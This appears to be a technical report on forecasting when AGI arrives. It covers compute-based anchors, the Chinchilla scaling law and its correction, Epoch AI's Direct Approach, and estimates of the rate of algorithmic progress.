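Alexander puts the gap between the models of 2020 and artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about 12 orders of magnitude (OOM). He reports that forecasters expected effective compute to grow by 3.6x a year and that it grew by 10.7x. Growth of 3.6x (0.556 OOM) a year would close the gap in about 22 years, around 2042, while growth of 10.7x (1.03 OOM) a year would close it in about 12 years, around 2032.

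The same division works for each anchor separately, starting from the 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP of GPT-3:

| Anchor | Gap from GPT-3 (OOM) | Years at 3.6x | Years at 10.7x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 4.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Short horizon | 7.5 | 13 | 7 |
| Genome | 10.0 | 18 | 10 |
| Medium horizon | 11.0 | 20 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 14.5 | 26 | 14 |
| Evolution | 17.5 | 31 | 17 |

Faster growth makes the forecast dates earlier and brings them closer together. An error of one OOM in the requirement shifts the date by 1.8 years at 3.6x growth per year, and by just under one year at 10.7x. Alexander's conclusion that the choice of horizon hardly matters is too strong, because the short and long horizons are 7 OOM apart, and even at the faster rate their dates are 2027 and 2034.

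#### Where the two rates come from

Alexander took his figures from a report card that John Crox published in 2025. Crox graded Tom Davidson's later model, which builds on Cotra's, against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections of what AI companies plan to do next. The observed 10.7x is the product of 3.6x growth in real compute and 3.0x from algorithmic progress.

Alexander's review gives 3.6x a year both for the growth that forecasters expected in effective compute and for the growth that Crox found in real compute. This may be a coincidence. Alexander puts expected algorithmic progress at 30% a year, and dividing 3.6 by 1.3 leaves 2.8x for expected growth in real compute, which is possible. But Cotra's own inputs after 2025 give 2.35x for effective compute. At that rate, 12 orders of magnitude take 32 years, which leads to 2052, her published median. The 3.6x better matches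 Davidson's model, whose median was 2043.

The observed rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's trend for frontier language models is 5x a year in real compute, and the increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was a little over 4x a year. Crox's 3.6x is lower, perhaps because it includes projected growth. At 5x, effective compute grows 15x a year and the 12 OOM take about 10 years. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary too, because they depend on which tasks a researcher measures. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives 4x to 4.5x a year instead of 3x.

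These corrections don't make the original forecast right, but they make it easier to see where it failed. Cotra's inputs for 2025 imply a largest training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26. That is remarkably close for a forecast made five years earlier, partly because two errors offset each other. Hardware was cheaper than she expected, and developers spent less. Epoch AI's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* put the price-performance of the best chips at 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, ten times Cotra's figure. At that price and 30% utilization, Grok 4's compute would have cost about $400 million, well under the $1 billion she expected.

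Almost all of the error up to 2025 therefore came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Over five years, growth of 3.0x a year instead of 1.26x makes a difference of 1.9 orders of magnitude. It is harder to judge whether Cotra was also wrong to expect growth in real compute to slow after 2025, because the largest known training run is still Grok 4's.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.68x a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she expected researchers to improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a transformative task. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for a third of the gap between 1.26x and 3.0x, and the study's lower estimate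 accounts for the rest. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

### From partial to full automation

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson kept the idea of a compute requirement but added a gap between partial and full automation. His best guess was that AI able to do all the cognitive work people do would require about 10^36 FLOP using 2022 algorithms. His best guess for the gap between that requirement and the one for AI able to do 20% of the work, measured by economic value, was about four orders of magnitude.

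The gap matters because in Davidson's model AI speeds up its own inputs once it can do part of the work. Automation makes the economy larger and AI more profitable, so investors spend more on training. AI also takes over some of the research on chips and algorithms, so each dollar buys more effective compute. At a constant 3.6x a year, four orders of magnitude would take seven years, but with this feedback Davidson's median was about three years. According to Alexander, the new model moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

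Epoch AI's GATE, an economic model of automation from 2025, uses the same structure. The user sets the effective compute needed for full automation, and AI takes over a growing share of tasks as effective compute approaches that level. Companies in GATE choose how much to invest based on expected returns, so the model calculates compute growth, which Cotra had to assume.

In both models, compute raises capability and capability in turn raises compute, so the reference series is no longer independent of capability. If this feedback were strong enough to bend the compute trend, the bend could help a forecaster estimate the gaps. Alexander thinks the feedback has barely begun, so for now both gaps are assumptions, and a forecaster who uses either model has to defend two gaps instead of one.

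When Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates, the forecast date for AGI moved to 2030 without any change to the compute requirement.

### Does the brain's compute matter at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, rejected the approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that the brain's computation has no bearing on how people will build AI. Alexander explains the reasoning in an earlier post on the dispute. Developers have to use a particular algorithm, which won't necessarily be as efficient as the brain's. Natural selection and laboratory research are also such different ways of designing a mind that the amount of computation one needed is no guide to how much the other will need.

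Yudkowsky imagined Open Philanthropy replying that Cotra's model has a term for algorithmic progress, and that its results aren't very sensitive to that term anyway. The claim about sensitivity has held up poorly, since algorithmic progress turned out to be the model's largest error. Representing algorithmic progress with a single term has held up better. Yudkowsky expected a change of paradigm too deep for any efficiency multiplier to describe, but Alexander finds no such change as of 2026. He counts only one kink in the trends since Cotra's report, when reasoning models sped up the growth of time horizons in 2024.

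Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions Cotra hadn't made. He had already argued, in a post about "bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines", that the anchors are useful for setting limits on the date. The evolution anchor fits this reading best. If repeating all of evolution's computation would be enough, any cleverer method should take less computation, so a forecaster can accept 10^41 FLOP as a ceiling without believing that AI research resembles evolution.

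Six years of smooth progress support Cotra's decision to measure progress in effective compute, but they don't settle the argument about the brain. They don't show how much effective compute a transformative model needs, and requirements of 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP are both compatible with everything that has happened since 2020. Alexander thinks her anchors match how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go. Only the second comparison could test the requirement, and he calls it subjective.

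Yudkowsky's expectations about dates have held up better so far than Cotra's. He expected AI well before 2050 because he thought that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better first. In Alexander's account of Yudkowsky's bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky gave even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Most forecasts discussed today are closer to 2030 than to 2052. But Cotra's requirement also gives an early date if a forecaster uses the observed growth rates, so the earlier forecasts aren't evidence against using the brain as an anchor.

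### How much rests on one or two parameters

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist accepted the framework for the sake of argument and asked which parts of it determined the answer. He concluded that the elaborate model's answer came mostly from its assumption that Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, would continue. If hardware keeps getting cheaper for long enough, a developer can eventually afford any amount of computation, even as much as all of evolution used. He added that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress was based on one study of image classifiers.

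Cotra's inputs support nostalgebraist's point for the later decades. Once spending reaches its ceiling, falling hardware prices account for just over half of the remaining growth in effective compute, and algorithms account for most of the rest. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that estimating when the compute will arrive is still useful if those assumptions hold. He also thinks AGI will probably come before Moore's law breaks down, in which case nostalgebraist picked the wrong parameter; the one nostalgebraist mentioned in passing turned out to matter most.

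The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar put median forecasts from a 2022 forecasting tournament into Cotra's model. They replaced its inputs for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress but left the anchors unchanged. The forecasts came from superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, who expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and spending to double every 8.4 years. The $35 million figure was already too low by 2023. With these inputs, the chance that a developer could afford a transformative model by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%. Cotra revised the model herself in 2022, and her median moved ten years earlier, to 2040.

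In 2020 Cotra called these inputs "much more tentative and unstable" than her distributions for the requirement, and said that her hardware forecasts were the most likely to be knowably wrong. However, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) points out, she entered all three inputs as single numbers. The final dates therefore reflected the uncertainty about the requirement but not about the growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the same criticism and concluded that the model was overconfident.

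At Cotra's post-2025 rates for spending and prices, and with no ceiling on spending, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude closes in 2052 if algorithms improve by 1.26x a year and in 2036 if they improve by 3.0x a year. Her published model gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the ones now in common use. A plausible range for the rate of algorithmic improvement would have raised that probability.

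## Training loss and data volume as anchors

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible token. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next, and the training loss is the average over many positions. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

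No measurement connected Cotra's compute requirement to the models of her day. Training loss can provide that connection because it falls smoothly as compute grows, and researchers can fit a formula to it using small models. But nobody knows in advance what loss a given capability requires.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the final loss L with this formula, known as the Chinchilla law after the model they built to test it:

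L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which isn't zero because nobody could guess every next word of a human text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The exponents α and β set how fast these losses shrink as N and D grow. With the corrected values given below, ten times the parameters cuts A/N^α to 45% of its size, and ten times the data cuts B/D^β to 43%.

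The loss floor E matters most in extrapolation. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) fits a formula without a floor to models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP. At 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the formula already predicts a lower loss than the best models reached, and the error grows as it is extrapolated further.

Two DeepMind models show how the terms trade off. Gopher and Chinchilla took almost the same compute, but Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The corrected constants give:

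| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

The difference in loss is only 0.026, yet Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the exam-style questions in the MMLU benchmark correctly and Gopher 60.0%.

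Gopher was too large for its data because developers had been following an earlier scaling law, which Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. Under that law, a tenfold increase in compute should go toward training a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow by about the same factor.

### The 2024 correction

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split between parameters and data in three ways, and fitting the formula was one of them. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate that fit. They recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure, and got different constants:

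| Constant | Original (unrounded) | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original estimates were reported with a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs, which suggested an error. The DeepMind team had averaged the fitting error over the data points instead of summing it, so their optimiser stopped too early. The published paper also rounded β to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants give about 20, which is consistent with the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla and with the results of its other two methods.

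Later checks support the correction. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the formula and gets nearly the same constants, though more flexible regression methods fit the points better. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original study were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20 whichever counts they used.

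The recommended dataset sizes from the two sets of constants diverge as compute grows. For a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, the original constants give 94 trillion tokens and the corrected ones give 36 trillion.

### How data follows compute

The rule of thumb is simpler than the full formula. Training compute is C = 6 · N · D, and with 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20. Substituting gives

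C = 0.3 · D², so D = √(C / 0.3)

At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a model with 2 trillion parameters needs about 41 trillion tokens. Data grows with the square root of compute, so ten times the compute needs only 3.2 times the data. If compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, data grows by 0.35.

Errors shift the forecast date more when the input grows more slowly. If a forecaster's value for the input is off by 0.3 OOM, a factor of two, dividing by the growth rate gives a date error of 0.43 years on the compute series and 0.86 years on the data series.

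This comparison assumes that the forecaster measures both inputs equally well. Someone who calculates D from C halves both the error and the slope, so the error in time stays at 0.43 years. Scatter in capability also causes no more error with data than with compute. One OOM of data corresponds to two OOM of compute, so b doubles when g halves, and the product b · g in the earlier lag formulas doesn't change. Data is the worse anchor when token counts come from rumours or incomplete disclosures that are as uncertain as the compute estimates.

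Actual datasets have grown faster than the square-root rule predicts, by 0.57 OOM a year according to Epoch AI. The ratio of tokens to parameters, r, explains most of the difference. Without fixing it at 20, the relation is

D = √(r · C / 6)

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3's ratio of training tokens to parameters (r) at about 1.7. Llama 3.1-405B's was about 40. Compute grew by 2.1 orders of magnitude between the two models, which by itself would have raised the data by 1.05. The data grew by 1.7, and the rise in r accounts for the rest.

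Developers first raised the ratio of training tokens to parameters to correct the undertraining of models like GPT-3. They now often go well past 20 tokens per parameter on purpose, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Whitfill and colleagues therefore correct for departures from the best ratio when they compare Llama and Qwen models.

In the reference series, r acts as another level offset. A fourfold error in r shifts D by 0.3 OOM, the same error as in the example above. If developers stopped raising r, data growth would fall back to 0.35 OOM a year, even with compute growing at the same rate. A forecaster who used only the data series might mistake the drop for a slowdown in AI progress.

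### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch AI propose a way to find the loss that a transformative model would need. They start from the idea that if an expert can't tell a model's work on a task from people's work, the model must be at least as competent as people at that task. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, gives the example of a code repository: if nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI produced it, the AI can program.

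Loss enters because it determines how quickly a judge can spot the model. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely people and the model are to write any given text. Every token provides a little evidence about its author, and the average amount per token is L − E, the model's loss above the floor. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% confident needs the odds to reach 9 to 1, which takes ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence. Leaving aside a small adjustment for wrong verdicts, the number of tokens the judge has to read is

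k = 2.2 / (L − E)

With the original constants, L − E is 0.227 for Chinchilla, so the ideal judge would need about 10 tokens. A human judge would miss most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu represent this with a slowdown factor S, the number of times more text a person needs:

k = 2.2 · S / (L − E)

No experiment had measured S, so Epoch AI polled its own staff to estimate it for the interactive version of the model. The resulting distribution has a median of 53.1, with 15% of the probability below 9.84 and 15% above 290. At the median value of S, a person would need to read about 500 tokens of Chinchilla's output.

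The forecaster must also choose k, the length of text over which the model has to pass as human. Epoch AI bases k on the length of scientific papers, which it estimates average about 5,600 tokens, and gives an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000. The midpoint of that interval on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000 tokens. At that length, with S at 53.1, the model needs an L − E of 0.0056, about 41 times smaller than Chinchilla's.

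The scaling law converts this into compute. When developers divide compute optimally between parameters and data, L − E falls in proportion to C^−0.155 with the original constants and C^−0.178 with the corrected ones. For k = 21,000, the requirements in FLOP are:

| Slowdown factor S | Original constants | Corrected constants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.84 | 7 × 10^38 | 1 × 10^36 |
| 53.1 | 1 × 10^34 | 8 × 10^31 |
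| 290 | 2 × 10^29 | 6 × 10^27 |

The slowdown factor, S, is the unknown offset in this forecast. Loss falls so slowly with compute that changing S by a factor of 10 moves the compute requirement by 6.5 OOM under the original constants. The top and bottom rows differ by 9.5 OOM, or more than 13 years of compute growth at 0.7 OOM a year. The choice of k has an even larger effect, since its 80% interval covers about 13 OOM of compute.

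The 2024 correction alone lowers the middle estimate by 2.2 orders of magnitude. The Direct Approach came before the correction, and Besiroglu was an author of both papers. The calculation also requires a model's loss to come within 0.0056 of the floor, E, which has a standard error of 0.03 in the corrected fit. Small models can't show whether the formula still holds that close to E.

#### An upper bound and a date

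Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as a soft upper bound, because imitating people is harder than matching their competence. A program can play excellent Go without playing like a person, and developers may find ways to build a capable model that need less compute than copying human text almost perfectly. To turn the bound into a central estimate, Epoch AI multiplies its distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured on a log scale, by five-sevenths, so a requirement of 10^34 FLOP becomes about 10^31.4.

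Epoch AI then adds projections of spending, hardware and algorithmic progress, and lowers the probability of requirements that existing models have already met. With its default settings, the chance of transformative AI is 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI warns that these figures aren't its authors' overall view. The chance of an early date is large partly because the distribution is wide, so it puts substantial probability on requirements that developers would soon reach.

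This model's offset can be measured, unlike those of the brain anchors. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest showing volunteers a text one word at a time and asking them to stop once they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. The volunteers would earn rewards for both speed and accuracy, and researchers would compare their performance with the ideal judge's. The experiment would also test whether S is the same for different models, as the method assumes. But even if it determined S to within a factor of two, the requirement would remain uncertain by 1.9 OOM in either direction, equivalent to 2.8 years of compute growth.

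Another problem is that the scaling law was fitted to a broad collection of text, mostly from the internet, while the method requires the model to approach the loss floor on scientific papers. Average loss can fall because a model gets better at predicting recipes or sports reports, without getting better at predicting scientific papers. The law's constants might also be different for scientific papers.

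### The horizon length hypothesis

The Direct Approach uses the length of a text to set the required loss. The horizon length hypothesis, which the brain anchors also use, connects task length to training more directly. It holds that the compute needed to learn a task grows in proportion to the task's horizon, which is the length of the feedback loops a learner improves through. Someone balancing a pole gets feedback in under a second, but someone running a company may wait months or years. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, puts the difference at up to eight orders of magnitude. If the hypothesis held in its simplest form, training a model to run a company would take up to 10^8 times as much compute as training a model of the same size to balance a pole.

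The hypothesis has some theoretical support. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards, longer tasks give noisier signals about which changes helped, and averaging out the noise takes proportionally more attempts. The hypothesis also assumes that the number of learning examples grows as a power of model size, with the same exponent for every task. Results for simple networks suggest an exponent of 1, which matches Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that data and parameters should grow together.

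Measurements on other tasks vary widely. One commenter on the post read its graph as showing exponents from about 0.3 to 1.6. In Cotra's formula, with 3 × 10^14 parameters and the other values unchanged, lowering the exponent from 0.8 to 0.3 would cut the requirement by 7 orders of magnitude, while raising it to 1.6 would add almost 12. The post's author replied that the measurements were noisy and that an exponent of 1 was still more likely than not. Even well-funded teams get such experiments wrong, as happened with Kaplan's law, which the Chinchilla law later replaced.

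The more serious objection is that developers can teach a model shorter tasks first and let it transfer what it learned, instead of training it on the long task from scratch. People learn to run companies partly this way, since much of what they need comes from conversations and small decisions with quick feedback. A long task's nominal horizon therefore probably overstates the training it needs, but nobody knows how to break the task into such parts and weigh them. The author concludes, with low confidence, that the hypothesis can't provide useful estimates of compute for transformative AI, and leans towards the shorter horizons in Cotra's range.

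Developers could instead apply the hypothesis to each stage of training separately. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, has a horizon of one token, and later stages have longer horizons. The author suggested experiments to test this but hadn't run them.

### When tokens stop measuring progress

A data anchor works best while developers train on new human text. By Epoch AI's count, the largest public collections hold about one OOM more text than the largest training datasets. Training datasets would reach that size in under two years at the recent growth rate, or in almost three at the square-root rate of 0.35 OOM a year.

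Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP. If training compute continued to grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from Grok 4, the largest run would use that much compute in mid-2027. The tokens would amount to roughly 160 trillion words, a large share of the public collections.

Developers can respond by training on the same text several times. Each pass adds to training compute but not to the amount of distinct text. The Chinchilla law does not show how much a repeated token contributes, because it was fitted only to models trained for less than one pass over their data. Forecasters will overestimate the data input if they count repeated tokens as new ones and underestimate it if they ignore them.

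Synthetic text raises a similar problem, since a trillion model-generated tokens may teach a model more or less than a trillion human-written ones. Validation loss, the loss on text that the developer kept out of training, reflects such differences. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares several strategies for expanding a dataset and finds that models with the same validation loss had about the same benchmark results, regardless of strategy or size. Loss is therefore a better reference than token count when data is scarce.

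Reinforcement learning weakens the data anchor further. A model produces its own attempts at a problem, and training reinforces the successful ones. The supply of tokens then depends on compute, so a forecaster who counts only human text sees no growth in training data while the model improves.

Some researchers think pretraining still limits what a model can do. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) points to a model that matched OpenAI's o1-preview at reasoning after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. The model could probably reason already, since so few examples could hardly have taught it to. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that developers struggle to add new skills after pretraining unless the later training lasts about as long as pretraining did. That exception could become important if developers spend as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

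Even if pretraining limits what a model can do, pretraining data may not predict how close the finished model comes to that limit. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates, for a given amount of pretraining compute, the best scores that models reach after all later training. Models that have only been pretrained already come close to those scores on knowledge-heavy tests, but fall well below them on mathematics and instruction-following. A forecaster can therefore rely more on pretraining data to predict what a model will know than how well it will reason.

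### Does loss predict task scores?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), counts scaling laws among the inputs to AI forecasts that have real predictive value. But the Chinchilla scaling law predicts loss, so a capability forecast also needs a reliable link between loss and task performance.

The evidence that task performance improves predictably as loss falls is mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse as loss fell. The choice of validation text also mattered. On one question-answering test, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when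 the researchers measured loss on web text, but later when they measured it on computer code.

A year later, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) took a more favourable view, citing a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. That study found that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they learned from the same data, even when their sizes and designs differ. The two results are compatible, because models with equal loss can have equal scores even when the curve from loss to scores is too irregular to extrapolate. For forecasters, the same-data condition is harder to meet than the same-loss condition, because competing developers train on different, mostly unpublished datasets.

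A model with lower pretraining loss can also perform worse after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares five groups of models. Within each group, the models differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during pretraining. Lower loss usually went with better reasoning after fine-tuning, but in three of the groups some models with lower loss did worse.

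Even a perfect link between loss and benchmark score would magnify errors in the predicted loss. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual two-step forecast of predicting loss from compute and then reading the score off an S-shaped curve. The target model, at 10^23 FLOP, was near the steepest part of the curve, where a small error in loss becomes a large error in accuracy. If a loss difference of 0.026 corresponds to 7.6 points on MMLU, as in the comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla, an error of 0.01 in loss corresponds to about 3 points.

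It takes care to predict loss that accurately. In their 2026 experiments, Lourie, Cho and colleagues found no usable scaling law in small models when they tried 4 or 16 training configurations per scale, and an accurate one only with 256. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative to the Chinchilla law's formula that, in one test, cut the error on the most distant models to about a sixth.

Researchers can also forecast downstream performance without using loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to compute and predicts the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error below 3 percentage points. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaces loss with measures designed for each task and extrapolates across about an 18-fold increase in compute.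 Frontier training compute grows by those factors in 1.2 and 1.8 years. With its original constants, the Direct Approach has a middle estimate 10 orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla's compute, or more than 14 years of growth at the same rate.

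## Algorithmic progress: an offset that moves

Estimates of the compute a capability needs go out of date because developers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open model released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier but scores far higher on MMLU. From this difference, Epoch AI's research survey *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. Such estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from better training data.

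In the alignment equation, algorithmic progress makes the level offset rise over time. If it rises at a constant rate and there is no lag, capability is

y = a + b · log C + c · t

C is training compute, the logarithm is to base 10, and c is the capability gained each year at constant compute. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by c/b OOM a year, or by a factor of 10^(c/b).

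At the frontier, compute itself rises steadily, so log C = x₀ + g · t. Substituting gives

y = (a + b · x₀) + (b · g + c) · t

As with the level and the lag, the data determine only a sum. If capability rises by s a year, then s = b · g + c, and every value of b comes with a value of c that fits equally well. Rearranging gives the rate of algorithmic progress:

c/b = s/b − g

The table applies this to the ECI, which rises by 14 points a year while compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude. Every row fits the frontier trend exactly.

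| b (points per OOM) | c (points per year) | Yearly fall in compute needed | ECI growth if compute slows to 0.3 OOM a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | none | 6 |
| 14 | 4.2 | 2x | 8.4 |
| 10 | 7 | 5x | 10 |
| 7 | 9.1 | 20x | 11.2 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 126x | 12 |

A modest disagreement about b leads to a large disagreement about algorithmic progress. Halving b from 10 to 5 raises the yearly factor for algorithmic progress from 5 to 126. The forecasts for a slowdown differ much less, by a factor of two across the whole table.

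Real models don't sit exactly on the trend, and their scatter lets a regression estimate b and c separately, though imprecisely. If the correlation between log compute and release date is 0.95, the standard errors of b and c are 3.2 times as large as they would be with no correlation.

### Fitting compute and date together

Separating b from c requires models that depart from the frontier trend, such as small models released late. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted the accuracy of published image classifiers jointly to compute, data and year, and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months.

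Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did the same for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla law and let each parameter and each token become more effective over time:

L = E + A/(N · e^(p·t))^α + B/(D · e^(q·t))^β

Since compute is proportional to N · D, algorithmic progress alone multiplies effective compute by e^(p + q) a year. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Effective compute therefore grew 2.7x a year, which people usually quote as 3x.

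By extrapolation, algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 multiplied effective compute by about 22,000, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. The product is a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. Physical compute supplied 6 of the 10.3 orders of magnitude, or 58%, which the paper describes as slightly under two-thirds.

Nobody has observed a saving of 22,000x. The largest savings in the dataset are below 10,000x, partly because early researchers never trained their models with large amounts of compute. The paper also warns that developers introduced new algorithms and larger models at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

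The choice of formula also matters for forecasting. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared around 90 versions of their model. In some, algorithms changed the exponents α and β instead of multiplying N and D, and these fitted nearly as well. A changed exponent makes an algorithm's advantage grow with compute, while a multiplier gives the same advantage at any scale.

### Taking the slope from model families

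*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares models within a family to avoid the correlation between compute and date. It combines results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, which Epoch AI rescales to make the ECI.

They first estimated b within three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. On average, one OOM of compute added 0.39 units of capability. They then subtracted the part of each model's score that its compute explained, and tracked the remainder. Among frontier models, it rose by 0.30 units a year. Dividing 0.30 by 0.39 gives 0.77 OOM a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell about 6x a year.

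Frontier scores rose by 0.55 units a year in total. The central estimate implies that developers would have made a little over half of that progress without increasing compute.

The uncertainty ranges from 1x to 50x a year and comes mostly from b. Using Llama 2 gives 4x a year, while using Llama 3.1, where extra compute helped less, gives 20x. Ho, Denain and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 differed and were suspicious of the result, but had no strong reason to leave it out.

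Their appendix shows that the estimate depends heavily on the method. Estimating b from all models together, ignoring release dates, gave 2.7x a year for the same frontier. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so b includes the effect of both. Fitting compute and date in one regression gave 20x, with an interval of 7x to 40x.

A further check compared earlier models with later ones that matched their scores using less compute. Across ten narrow bands of capability, the compute needed fell by a median of about 10x a year, with a range of 2x to 400x. Such comparisons can be very misleading over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that fivefold monthly saving would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

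Whitfill and colleagues applied the same strategy to METR's time horizon instead of benchmark scores. Using their slope of 0.454 from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, they estimated algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x. The estimate depends on the period over which horizon growth is measured. In this report's first worked example, the horizon grew by 0.73 OOM a year, and using that rate in s/b − g with the same slope gives 8x a year.

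### Removing one innovation at a time

Experiments avoid the correlation because a researcher can change the algorithm and hold everything else constant. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach of MIT and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one component at a time with an older one. They measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

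Most components saved less than 2x. In the experiments, all the changes from an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, to the modern Transformer saved 7.9x combined. Multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding generous estimates from other research for better datasets, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token) brought the total to 76x. The regression's estimate of 22,000x was 290 times larger.

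Scale explains much of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They estimated that the saving was about 77 times at the scale of notable models in 2017. Removing all the components developers had added to Transformers since 2017 barely changed how fast loss fell with compute, so those later improvements seem to save about the same factor of compute at any scale.

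They extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they used as the 2023 level:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352x |
| From Kaplan's split of parameters and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7x |
| All other innovations | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

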